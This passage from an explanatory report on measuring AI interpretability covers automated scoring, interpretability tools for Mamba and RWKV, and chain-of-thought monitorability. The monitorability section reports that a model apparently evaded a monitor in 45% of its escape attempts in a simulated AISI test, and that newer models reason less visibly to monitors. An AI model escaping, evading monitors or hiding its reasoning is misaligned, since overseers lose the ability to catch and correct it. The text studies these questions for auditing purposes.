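Testing every unit of hundreds of networks with people would cost more than a billion dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore automated the image-matching test. Their program estimates the probability of a correct choice in each trial:

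p = σ(α × [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the two sets of examples. A separate neural network, tuned to match people's judgements, measures the average similarity s between an image and a set. The function σ turns the result into a probability, and the constant α brings the scores into the same range as people's.

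Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.7 to the strong examples and 0.4 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.5 and 0.6. The expression in square brackets is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. This is positive, so the program favours the correct answer. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The researchers first compared the program with the responses from 2023. Across the nine networks and several versions of the test, its averages correlated at 0.98 with people's. This figure probably overstates how well the program separates networks, because it seems to include the harder versions of the test, which lowered scores a lot. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the researchers' estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data.

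They also used the program to predict which untested units people would find easiest and hardest. It selected the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in each of two networks, and 236 new participants then took the test. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

This is strong evidence that the program predicts performance on this particular test. But it has the same flaw as the test, since it also compares the new images with the weakly activating examples. It even gave an untrained network a score above chance, apparently because many of that network's units respond to colour.

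### Do other automatic scores predict human performance?

Measures have been less reliable when researchers have not calibrated them on a specific human task. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automatic measures of explanation quality with experiments on people and found that the automatic measures did not capture what mattered for human understanding.

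*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the correctness of attributions for artificial time series and asked people to predict the classifier's decisions. More correct explanations did not necessarily lead to better predictions. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that people have learned anything about a model, though it is still valuable because they should not learn false things about it.

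Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's outputs from its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this, citing earlier evidence that explanations with higher scores on such tests also tend to be rated more useful by people. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used as the second model can bypass the explanations. If it can predict the output from the input alone, a good score is not evidence that the explanation helped. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds that developers could exploit shortcuts in automated tests to inflate their scores.

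### Do more accurate models cost understanding?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Bell's models give her some support. The most accurate black box and the most accurate readable model were within one percentage point of each other in both studies:

| Type of model | Accuracy, students | Accuracy, houses | Correct among the 25% ranked highest, students | Correct among the 25% ranked highest, houses |
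|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best black box | 89% | 89% | 77% | 85% |
| Best readable model | 88% | 88% | 77% | 78% |

The black box had a clear advantage in the last column, which matters if a tax office can inspect only a quarter of houses. Participants did not use the most accurate model of either type, so these figures do not show how well people would understand those models.

In the largest comparison of vision models, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their automated score to 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less understandable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. GoogLeNet had the highest average score, but the averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, so most networks differed little.

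The same pattern appeared during the training of a single ResNet-50. Its score jumped in the first round and then declined as its accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and understanding, but with only six networks they could have missed even a fairly strong one. A moderate tendency across existing networks also doesn't prove that developers must give up accuracy to make a network understandable. DINOv3 was easier to understand than DINOv2, and its developers had explicitly encouraged it to learn local features.

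### Would trained auditors get the same results?

None of these experiments tested auditors. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that tests of whether explanations are useful to people often do not require experts. Doing without experts is plausible for matching images, which takes no special knowledge, but less so for reading a formula or a tree. Training could probably stop people from assuming that the top feature in a tree is the most important, so Bell's results may underestimate how well auditors would understand readable models.

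Trained participants might also notice differences that others miss. Before the 2023 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a pilot on themselves and other members of their lab. They found a gap of 10 percentage points between GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deceptive changes to images, and decided that a gap of this size would matter in practice. Among the online workers in the main experiment, no two networks differed by that much. The pilot was small, so this could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that auditors will find two models equally understandable just because the public does.

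## Can language models of different families be compared?

Several tools for examining the inside of a language model work on both transformers and state space models, but their scores also depend on design details that have little to do with how understandable a model is. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have begun to score how much this text reveals about a model's behaviour. Such a score can be used for any family of model that writes out its reasoning, but it gives little information about the network that produced the text.

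### Tools for looking inside

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In most current models, each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most tools for examining a model's internals read or change it.

| Tool | How it works | What it needs from the model |
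|---|---|---|
| Probe | A simple classifier learns to predict something from the vectors, such as whether a statement is true | Vectors from at least one layer |
| Activation steering | Researchers take the average vector for examples of a behaviour, subtract the average for examples of the opposite, and add the difference while the model runs | Vectors that researchers can change during a run |
| Logit lens | Researchers apply the model's last step, which turns vectors into predicted tokens, to an earlier layer | Layers that add to a running total |
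| Tuned lens | The same, after a correction that researchers train for each layer | The same |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features | Vectors, and usually a new autoencoder for each layer of each model |
| Circuit analysis | Researchers alter parts of the model to find the group that carries out a task | Knowledge of how the parts connect, which differs between families |

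Only circuit analysis depends heavily on the model family. The other tools don't require an attention mechanism, so in principle they should work on models without one.

### What carried over to Mamba and RWKV

By 2024, two alternatives to the transformer, Mamba and RWKV, could match the performance of transformers of the same size. Mamba is a state space model, and RWKV uses a form of linear attention. Both carry a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called the state. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether three findings about transformers also held for these models.

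The first finding was that steering works. The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. The fairest comparison was between a Mamba model and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and for several behaviours it had almost no effect. RWKV responded less than the transformer Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more steadily.

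These effects are hard to compare because the vectors in different models have very different lengths. A steering vector of a fixed length could be large relative to one model's vectors and small relative to another's. Paulo and colleagues therefore left the steering vectors at their natural length and reported the largest effect at any layer. Reporting the largest effect favours models with more layers, which have more chances to produce a large one. Mamba and RWKV could also be steered through their state, which has no counterpart in a transformer.

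The second finding was that, in both Mamba and RWKV, a tuned lens predicts the next token better than a logit lens, and its predictions improve from layer to layer. But the lenses did much worse on Mamba's early layers than on the other models' early layers. The Mamba models use the same table to convert tokens to vectors and vectors back to tokens, so at an early layer a lens mostly returns the token the model has just read. An auditor who ranked the models by how well the lenses predict the next token would largely be measuring the effect of this shared table.

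The third experiment tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. In the results below, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

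| Type of probe | Mamba | BTLM (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Mamba scored higher than BTLM with each of these probes, by margins ranging from 0.01 to 0.24. A related test, which tried to detect Bob questions as anomalies, worked slightly better on BTLM. The task affected scores far more than the model family did. Averaged over all the probes, both models scored 0.92 on judging sentiment and about 0.5 on squaring numbers.

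Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools largely work on these architectures without modification. They did not test circuit analysis.

### Rebuilding attention maps for Mamba

A transformer computes attention weights explicitly, so anyone with white-box access can map how much each token drew on the others. Mamba does not compute these weights, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) shows how to derive them.

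In simplified form, a Mamba layer multiplies its state by a factor A at each step, adds the new token x multiplied by B, and multiplies the result by C to get its output. After three tokens, the output is

C₃ × (A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃)

If every B and C is 1, A₂ is 0.5 and A₃ is 0.9, this comes to 0.45x₁ + 0.9x₂ + x₃. The numbers 0.45, 0.9 and 1 serve as attention weights. They change with the text, as a transformer's do, because Mamba calculates A, B and C from the input.

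Mamba's attention maps only partly resemble a transformer's. A transformer's attention weights are positive and add up to 1, whereas Mamba's can be negative and add up to any total. Mamba also has far more maps. Each layer of a small vision Mamba has 384, one per channel, while each layer of a comparable vision transformer has three, one per attention head. Ali and colleagues averaged Mamba's maps across channels to produce a version of attention rollout for it. An auditor should not assume that a rollout score for Mamba means the same as one for a transformer.

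*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) instead adapted relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs, keeping the total constant. In Mamba, the total changed at three points. One is a gate that multiplies two input-dependent quantities. The remedy is similar to the one Mehri and colleagues used for the same problem in vision transformers.

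The correction made a large difference. The researchers deleted parts of photographs from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. The gap was 4.7 for the corrected method, 2.4 for rollout and about zero for uncorrected gradients. Like the deletion score, this gap depends on the scale of a model's output, so it cannot be used to rank models. On a set of medical biographies, the corrected method's score rose from 3.9 for the smallest Mamba to 7.1 for the largest, possibly just because the larger model's outputs cover a wider range.

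Mamba also has a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, which the derived attention maps leave out. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) includes it, but the resulting map can only be approximate because the convolution is followed by a curved function, SiLU. Suppose two tokens each contribute 1. SiLU turns their sum into 1.76, but turns each one separately into 0.73, or 1.46 in total, so the remaining 0.30 can't be assigned to either token alone.

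Retraining Mamba without this function makes the map exact. In one test, the retrained model translated almost as well as the original, but an auditor who studied it would be explaining a different model from the one deployed.

Pitorro and Treviso tested the maps on models that had learned to copy a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should depend mainly on its original. On the first version of Mamba, the best LATIM map scored 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. MambaLRP scored only 0.40, although it had scored best in the tests in its own paper. This may be because the researchers could take LATIM's map from the layer where copying took place, while MambaLRP's map covers the whole network. In matching words in a translation, MambaLRP did better than the version of LATIM that also covers the whole network, so the best method depends on the test, as it does with images.

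### What still does not transfer

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, reports that researchers have adapted steering, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and some circuit analysis to Mamba or RWKV, with varying success. It also describes gaps for several designs:

- **State space and recurrent models:** researchers still have to work out how the state stores information and how to trace cause and effect through its updates.
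- **Diffusion language models:** these fill in many tokens at once over several passes. Many existing tests treat the next token, such as "yes" or "no", as the sign of a behaviour, so they do not directly apply.
- **Mixture-of-experts models:** a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A common test of cause and effect replaces an internal vector with one from another run. Here, that can also change which experts the router picks later, and the two effects are hard to separate.

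Many modern language models are mixture-of-experts transformers, so a method that works on one transformer may fail on another.

Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness, which is that they only approximate the model, whatever its family. Rudin saw the same weakness in all after-the-fact explanations. In the survey's example, researchers search the approximation for signs of deception and find none, but the original model could still be deceptive.

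### Recovering a rule that researchers planted

A tool that examines a model's internals is hard to judge when nobody knows how the model reached its decision. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the rule themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a transformer with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a decision tree. Each case had ten fields, such as price or colour, and each tree used between one and four of them. They produced 720 models with different trees.

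A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give confident explanations based on fields the tree did not use, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

An AI agent then saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In some tests, it also saw the model's own explanations or the output of one internal tool. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

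| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder with gradients | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
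| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Truthful explanations helped the agent most, but misleading ones left it slightly worse off than no explanation. Relevance patching, which combines gradients with relevance propagation, was the best internal tool and helped by four to six points in every column. The lens, the autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

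Zhong and colleagues also examined why most tools failed. The logit lens mostly picked up what was in the input rather than what affected the decision. Which field was being examined accounted for 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the tree used that field accounted for only about 2%. Relevance patching did pick up what affected the decision, with corresponding figures of 3% and 56%.

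Even the gains from relevance patching look modest next to the results of a simple program that was given only the ten decisions. The program searched for decision trees that fitted those decisions and took a majority vote among the trees, which gave 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. That is about as good as plain gradients, even though the program had no access to the model's internals. But it had the advantage of being designed for decision trees, and an auditor would rarely know what form a model's rule takes.

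The results also show how much a model's form matters. A person can read the second lender's tree in seconds. But when a language model without training in explanation followed a tree with the same number of levels, the agent predicted only 70.9% of the model's decisions with relevance patching and 64.5% with no tool. The agent often identified the right fields but not the exact cut-offs.

Pando cannot rank model families, because all 720 models came from the same transformer. The tools might do better on other tasks or with an agent that made better use of their output. The ready-made autoencoders may have suited the fine-tuned models less well than they suited the original Gemma 2. Still, short rules with ten labelled fields are much simpler than anything an auditor is likely to face in a large language model.

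### What SAEBench and MIB compare

Two benchmarks from 2025 are useful for choosing tools, but they do not compare model families either. SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, runs eight tests on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Among other things, the tests measure how well an autoencoder separates different concepts and whether removing a feature removes the matching behaviour. Autoencoders that did better on the usual technical measures were not reliably better in practical use.

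MIB, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, has two parts. One tests how well a method finds the components a model uses for a task. The other tests how well it finds where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the digit carried in a sum. In the second part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary units.

Both benchmarks use more than one language model, but all the models are transformers. A method could score higher on Llama than on Gemma because Llama is easier to analyse, because it performs the task differently, or because the method suits it better. With sparse autoencoders, the difference could also come from how well each model's autoencoder was trained.

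### Scoring written reasoning

Many current language models write a chain of thought before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text to predict aspects of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a task. Monitorability is how well such predictions work.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025, measures it with a simple formula:

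score = share of bad cases that the monitor flags × share of harmless cases that it does not flag

Suppose a bank tests two AI assistants on 1,000 loan files each. The bank has told both to ignore applicants' postcodes, but each assistant uses the postcode in 100 files. A monitor reads the assistants' reasoning and flags the files in which they appear to have used the postcode.

| | Flagged, of 100 bad cases | Flagged, of 900 harmless cases | Cases judged correctly | Score |
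|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 80 | 90 | 89% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Second assistant | 50 | 9 | 94% | 0.50 × 0.99 = 0.50 |
| Either assistant, if the monitor never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 × 1 = 0 |

The monitor is right more often about the second assistant, but only because harmless cases are so common. It misses half of the bad ones, which lowers its score. A monitor that flagged files at random would score at most 0.25.

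The score depends on both the monitor and the model, so an auditor has to use the same monitor for every model (OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists a weak monitor as one of several reasons why monitoring can fail even when the reasoning is informative. The score is also sensitive to the number of bad cases. If an assistant used the postcode in only four files, one missed case would lower the first factor of its score by 25 points, and if it never used the postcode, the score would be undefined.

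To calculate the score, researchers also need to know what the model did. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of test from OpenAI's collection. In one, researchers add something that may influence the answer, such as a hint, and the monitor tries to detect any influence. In another, the monitor tries to work out which steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied. In the third, it predicts a property of the final answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task without the information it needed. The monitor does not see the final answer in any of these tests.

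### How models compare, and why scores are falling

In the 2025 measurements, most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A model's score therefore depends partly on how long its user lets it reason. OpenAI's announcement of these results, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Earlier in 2025, researchers from several organisations had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this advantage might be fragile.

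Evidence from OpenAI's next generation of models supported the warning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as reporting lower monitorability than for earlier models. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, looked for causes by studying two abilities related to monitorability, rather than monitorability itself: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which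 rewards a model for good answers, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

Neither ability is a precise substitute for the score. OpenAI found in March 2026 that control over the reasoning decreased with more training after the initial stage, but the November study found that some training of this kind can increase it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control and monitorability in 12 models depended on the task and the test.

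These comparisons also mix the effect of architecture with those of size, data and training. A study of looped language models comes closer to isolating architecture. These models run the same layers several times before producing each token, so researchers can vary the amount of hidden computation without changing the weights. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models on eight tasks, with four loops and with eight. Monitorability changed on some tasks, and neither the length of the reasoning nor the models' success at the tasks explained the changes. Auditors who test such a model should therefore report how many loops it ran.

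The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar trend across developers, using a broader definition of monitorability in which monitors can also examine a system's actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

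One of AISI's results shows how the choice of cases can affect a comparison. In a simulated escape test, Claude Mythos 5.2 got past a monitor that saw only its actions in 45% of the runs in which it tried to escape, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. An earlier model that never refused and escaped unnoticed in 14% of its runs would look much safer if only attempts were counted, but almost the same if all runs were counted.

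### Why the score does not measure transparency

A monitorability score is undefined for a model that reasons without text. Given an empty transcript, the monitor would score 0 by flagging nothing and at most 0.25 by guessing. A model that wrote misleading reasoning could get the same score, so it seems better to leave the score blank, as Nishankar and colleagues did for attention methods that could not run on a network.

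A missing or low value would not indicate whether a model is transparent. The first lender's linear score, for example, produces no written reasoning, but anyone can read its five weights and check every decision. A large language model could write reasoning that reveals every misuse of a postcode and still have billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

Training can also change the score without making the network easier to understand. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method improved monitorability in three test models after earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. Pando's models all shared one architecture, but their explanations were helpful or misleading depending on what they had learned to write.

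Monitorability is still worth measuring, because an overseer can use informative reasoning to catch misconduct without understanding the network. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test data and its scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so outside auditors can run many of the same tests. They also need access to the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May OpenAI showed its customers only summaries, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. An auditor who scored a summary would partly be measuring how well it reflected the original reasoning.

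## What common measures have been proposed for auditors?

Researchers have proposed several measures that an auditor could use on more than one kind of model, but these cover different things. One counts rules and features. Another tracks how a ranking of applicants changes when each feature is left out, and another estimates how many questions a text answers. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) report four properties of an explanation separately. None of the proposals has an agreed pass mark, and none is enough by itself to show that one model is easier to understand than another.

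### What auditors and insurers need

A 2025 position paper argues that private auditors, insurers, certification bodies and procurement agencies need standard metrics as much as regulators do. Without them, a company can offer almost any explanation, and no one has an agreed basis for rejecting it. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the investment industry, also notes that no universal benchmarks exist for the quality of explanations.

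According to the position paper, a good metric should:

- reward explanations that are faithful to the model and stable
- resist tampering, so that nobody can improve a result just by changing the test's settings
- adapt to different industries
- be cheap enough to run on large language models
- fit the law, for example by helping people to contest decisions about them.

The paper doesn't offer a metric that meets all these requirements, and most existing ones would fail the requirement on tampering. In the wafer audit, for example, replacing zeros with a blur changed which network ranked first.

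Some of the requirements also conflict. A metric with many settings is easier to adapt to a hospital or a bank, but a company can adjust those settings until its model looks good.

The main objection to common measures is that medicine and finance need such different explanations that no single metric could suit both. The paper proposes a compromise in which every industry would use the same core tests of faithfulness and stability, then add its own measures and the judgement of its experts. This seems sensible, but the core results would be comparable only if everyone also ran the tests with the same settings.

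### Counting rules and features

*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) lists four measures that Rosenfeld proposed for explanations that consist of rules: performance difference, number of rules, number of features and stability.

Suppose a lender's neural network is right for 88% of applicants when it predicts whether they will repay, and the lender explains it with six if-then rules that use four features. Used in place of the network, the rules are right for 83% of applicants. The performance difference is 5 percentage points, the number of rules is 6, and the number of features is 4. Lower is better for all three. The measures have no common scale, so the result is three numbers rather than a single score.

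The rules can be unfaithful to the network even when the performance difference is small. If the rules and the network were each right for 88% of applicants but made their mistakes on different people, the difference would be zero, yet they would disagree about 24% of applicants. An auditor can instead measure how often the rules and the network agree.

Like decision complexity, the number of rules depends on how the model is written, so it is hard to compare across model families. We can describe the three-level tree that refuses our applicant with one rule for refusals or three for approvals. The other lender's score with five yes-or-no features has no rules, but a programmer could convert it into rules, such as one that approves anyone with fewer than two late payments, an income of at least $45,000 and at least two years in their job.

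| | Rules for refusals | Rules for approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Three-level tree | 1 | 3 |
| Linear score with five yes-or-no features | 7 | 6 |

The tree needs fewer rules in both columns, but the linear score looks seven times as complex as the tree in one column and only twice as complex in the other. Written as a points table, the same score has five lines.

Stability is similarly difficult to measure. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) calls it an open question how to measure the similarity of explanations in different forms, such as rules and trees. For rules, the paper compares the features in the explanations from repeated runs. If one run produces rules about income, late payments and time in the job, and another produces rules about income, late payments and debt, they share two of the four features, so the stability is 0.5.

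An auditor could extend this calculation to trees and linear scores, which also use named features. But two trees could get a perfect score by using the same features, even with very different cut-offs.

These measures are easy to compute and need no human participants, but it is less clear whether they predict how well people understand a model. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, a similar count was clearly related to people's mistakes only for decision trees. The counts therefore seem most useful for comparing sets of rules.

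### Measuring changes in a ranking

Babaei, Giudici and Raffinetti proposed a score that uses only a model's predictions, so it works for any type of model that produces a number for each case. It measures how much the ranking of the cases changes when a feature is removed from the model.

Suppose an auditor ranks five loan applicants by a model's predicted risk of default, with rank 1 as the lowest risk. The auditor then repeats the ranking twice, once without the applicants' late payments and once without their income.

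| Applicant | Predicted risk | Rank with all features | Rank without late payments | Rank without income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 20% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carla | 40% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| David | 60% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Elif | 90% | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The auditor multiplies each applicant's original risk by their new rank and adds up the results to get a total, T. The score is

score of a feature = 1 − (T − lowest possible T) / (highest possible T − lowest possible T)

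T is highest when the ranking stays the same, which here gives 10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 40 × 3 + 60 × 4 + 90 × 5 = 860. It is lowest when the ranking is reversed, which gives 460. Without late payments, T is 710, so the score for late payments is 1 − (710 − 460)/(860 − 460) = 0.375. Without income, T is 850, so the score for income is 0.025. This model's ranking therefore depends much more on late payments than on income.

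A score of 0 means the ranking did not change, and 1 means it was completely reversed. A random new ranking would score 0.5 on average.

The score depends partly on the gaps between a model's predictions, so using it to compare models can mislead, even though its scale is fixed. If another model ranked the five applicants in the same ways but predicted risks of 30% for Carla and 40% for David, late payments would score 0.5 instead of 0.375.

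The auditor also has to decide how to remove a feature. They can retrain the model without it or give every applicant the average value. A retrained model may make up for the missing feature by using a related one, so the two methods can produce different scores.

A more serious objection is that the score measures how much a model depends on a feature, not how easily people can understand the model. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) applied the score to a linear regression and a neural network that predicted companies' environmental, social and governance ratings.

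| Feature | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sector | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Each of five financial variables | Below 0.01 | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Average of all six | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The neural network's average is almost five times the linear regression's. The paper suggests this is probably because the network spreads importance more evenly across the features, not because it is more explainable.

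The score is more useful for a narrower question, such as whether two lenders' models depend on applicants' postcodes. An auditor could remove the postcode from both models in the same way, even if only one of them is linear, and compare how far the rankings change.

### How many questions does an explanation answer?

Sovrano and Vitali score the text that accompanies a model. They start from a philosophical theory in which explaining means answering questions with the intention of helping somebody understand. Their measure, the degree of explainability, estimates how well a text answers many simple questions about a topic. A computer calculates it in five steps:

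1. The auditor lists the aspects that need explaining, such as an applicant's risk and the factors that affect it.
2. The program splits the text into short clauses.
3. It combines each aspect with general questions, such as "what", "why", "how" and "when".
4. A language model rates how relevant each clause is to each question. The program discards near-duplicates and clauses with a rating below 0.15.
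5. The program adds up the remaining ratings for each question about each aspect, then averages these totals over all the aspects and questions.

For example, Sovrano and Vitali chose six aspects of heart disease and scored a sentence that explained angina as a shortage of oxygen in the heart. The sentence scored 0.57 for "why", zero for "who" and 0.29 overall. A sentence about getting an article into a journal scored zero throughout.

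They tested the measure on two systems. One was a neural network that approved or refused loans, with an explanation of what an applicant would need to change. The other used boosted trees to predict heart disease, with SHAP values as the explanation.

| Text | Aspects to explain | Score, loan system | Score, heart system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output alone | Output and main factors | 0.46 | 0.53 |
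| Output and explanation | Output and main factors | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Output and explanation | Topics in a quiz for users | 1.19 | 0.21 |
| Output, explanation and many web pages | Topics in a quiz for users | 18.75 | 21.59 |

As expected, adding an explanation raised the score. The researchers also used results from two earlier experiments, one with 103 online participants for the loan system and one with 89 students for the heart system. People with access to the web pages did better on quiz questions that the basic explanation could not answer.

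This is evidence that the measure can detect whether a text contains useful answers, but not that it measures how explainable a model is. Many of the quiz questions tested general knowledge, such as what counts as a credit inquiry or what high cholesterol does to the body. Adding the web pages raised the loan system's score almost 16-fold without revealing anything more about the neural network. A lender that used an opaque model and supplied a long guide to credit reports could therefore score far higher than one that used a simple decision tree and a one-page notice.

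The scores also have no upper limit, because each relevant clause adds to the total. Sovrano and Vitali considered using an average instead, but then a long text and a short one could no longer be compared by how much they explain. Changing the list of aspects lowered the heart system's score from 1.49 to 0.21, although the text was the same. Using a different language model for the ratings also changed the scores, but in every test the text with more information still scored higher.

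The measure also doesn't test whether the text is true, so a detailed but false account of a refusal could score as well as an accurate one. Sovrano and Vitali reply that truth and explainability are separate properties, and that auditors should combine their measure with one that checks correctness. This is a fair reply, but it means auditors can't rely on the score alone.

The measure is best suited to checking whether a company's documents cover a fixed list of topics. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* that a metric for the EU's AI Act, then only a proposal, should focus on risks, work with any model, take users' goals into account, and be intelligible and accessible. A score based on text can work with any model, but only because it doesn't examine the model.

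### The FDA researchers' four criteria

In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA proposed a framework for AI that helps doctors interpret medical images. The journal version (2026) notes that the framework does not represent the agency's policy.

Their case study used a CNN that looks for breast lesions in mammograms. The 150 test images, half of which contained a lesion, were computer-generated, so the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They could also vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with real patients.

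They compared two ways of making heatmaps. Eigen CAM highlights the dominant patterns in the network's feature maps, while Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures how the output changes.

| Criterion | What it measures | Test in the case study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar images get similar explanations | Change the radiation dose or rotate the image | Heatmaps varied noticeably, although the model's accuracy was stable |
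| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches expert knowledge | Compare the heatmap with the lesion's true position | Ablation CAM did better |
| Fidelity | Whether the explanation reflects how the model works | Scramble parts of the network, or hide the highlighted area | Ablation CAM did better |
| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps doctors do their job | None | Not tested |

The results go on a scorecard, which also lists the explanation method and software, the intended users and task, and the situations in which the method fails. This information would help an auditor notice, for example, when two companies had used different versions of Grad-CAM. The framework has no pass marks because Lago and colleagues think each medical use needs its own.

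The case study compared two explanation methods on one network, so it did not test whether the scorecard can rank different models. The researchers designed the framework for CNNs and mainly for heatmaps. They suggest that the same criteria could be a starting point for assessing counterfactuals or SHAP values, but an auditor would need different tests for those.

The order of the criteria is also open to criticism. Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility and fidelity, and involving doctors only if an explanation passes all three. But a faithful heatmap of a flawed model, such as an X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital's label, would fail the plausibility test. An auditor who stopped there could miss the audit's most important finding.

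Lago and colleagues give a similar example and say that plausibility and fidelity need independent evaluation. They chose the order to avoid wasting doctors' time on poor explanations. An auditor could save that time and still catch the flaw by always running both tests and treating a faithful but implausible heatmap as a warning about the model.

The fidelity test has a weakness too. In one example, the researchers hid the area that a heatmap highlighted most. The model's prediction did not change but the heatmap changed a lot, and they took this as a sign of higher fidelity. A deletion test would suggest lower fidelity, because the prediction apparently did not depend on that area. In the journal version, the researchers also acknowledge that a loss of accuracy after such changes to the input can have several causes.

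Elangovan and Ting point out that the consistency test uses only one explanation method at a time. A network's heatmaps could stay similar under noise and rotation but look quite different with another method. They suggest extending the framework to cover differences between methods.

### What Quantus and OpenXAI standardize

Quantus and OpenXAI are software toolkits that calculate existing metrics. They save auditors from writing their own code, which can introduce differences unrelated to the models.

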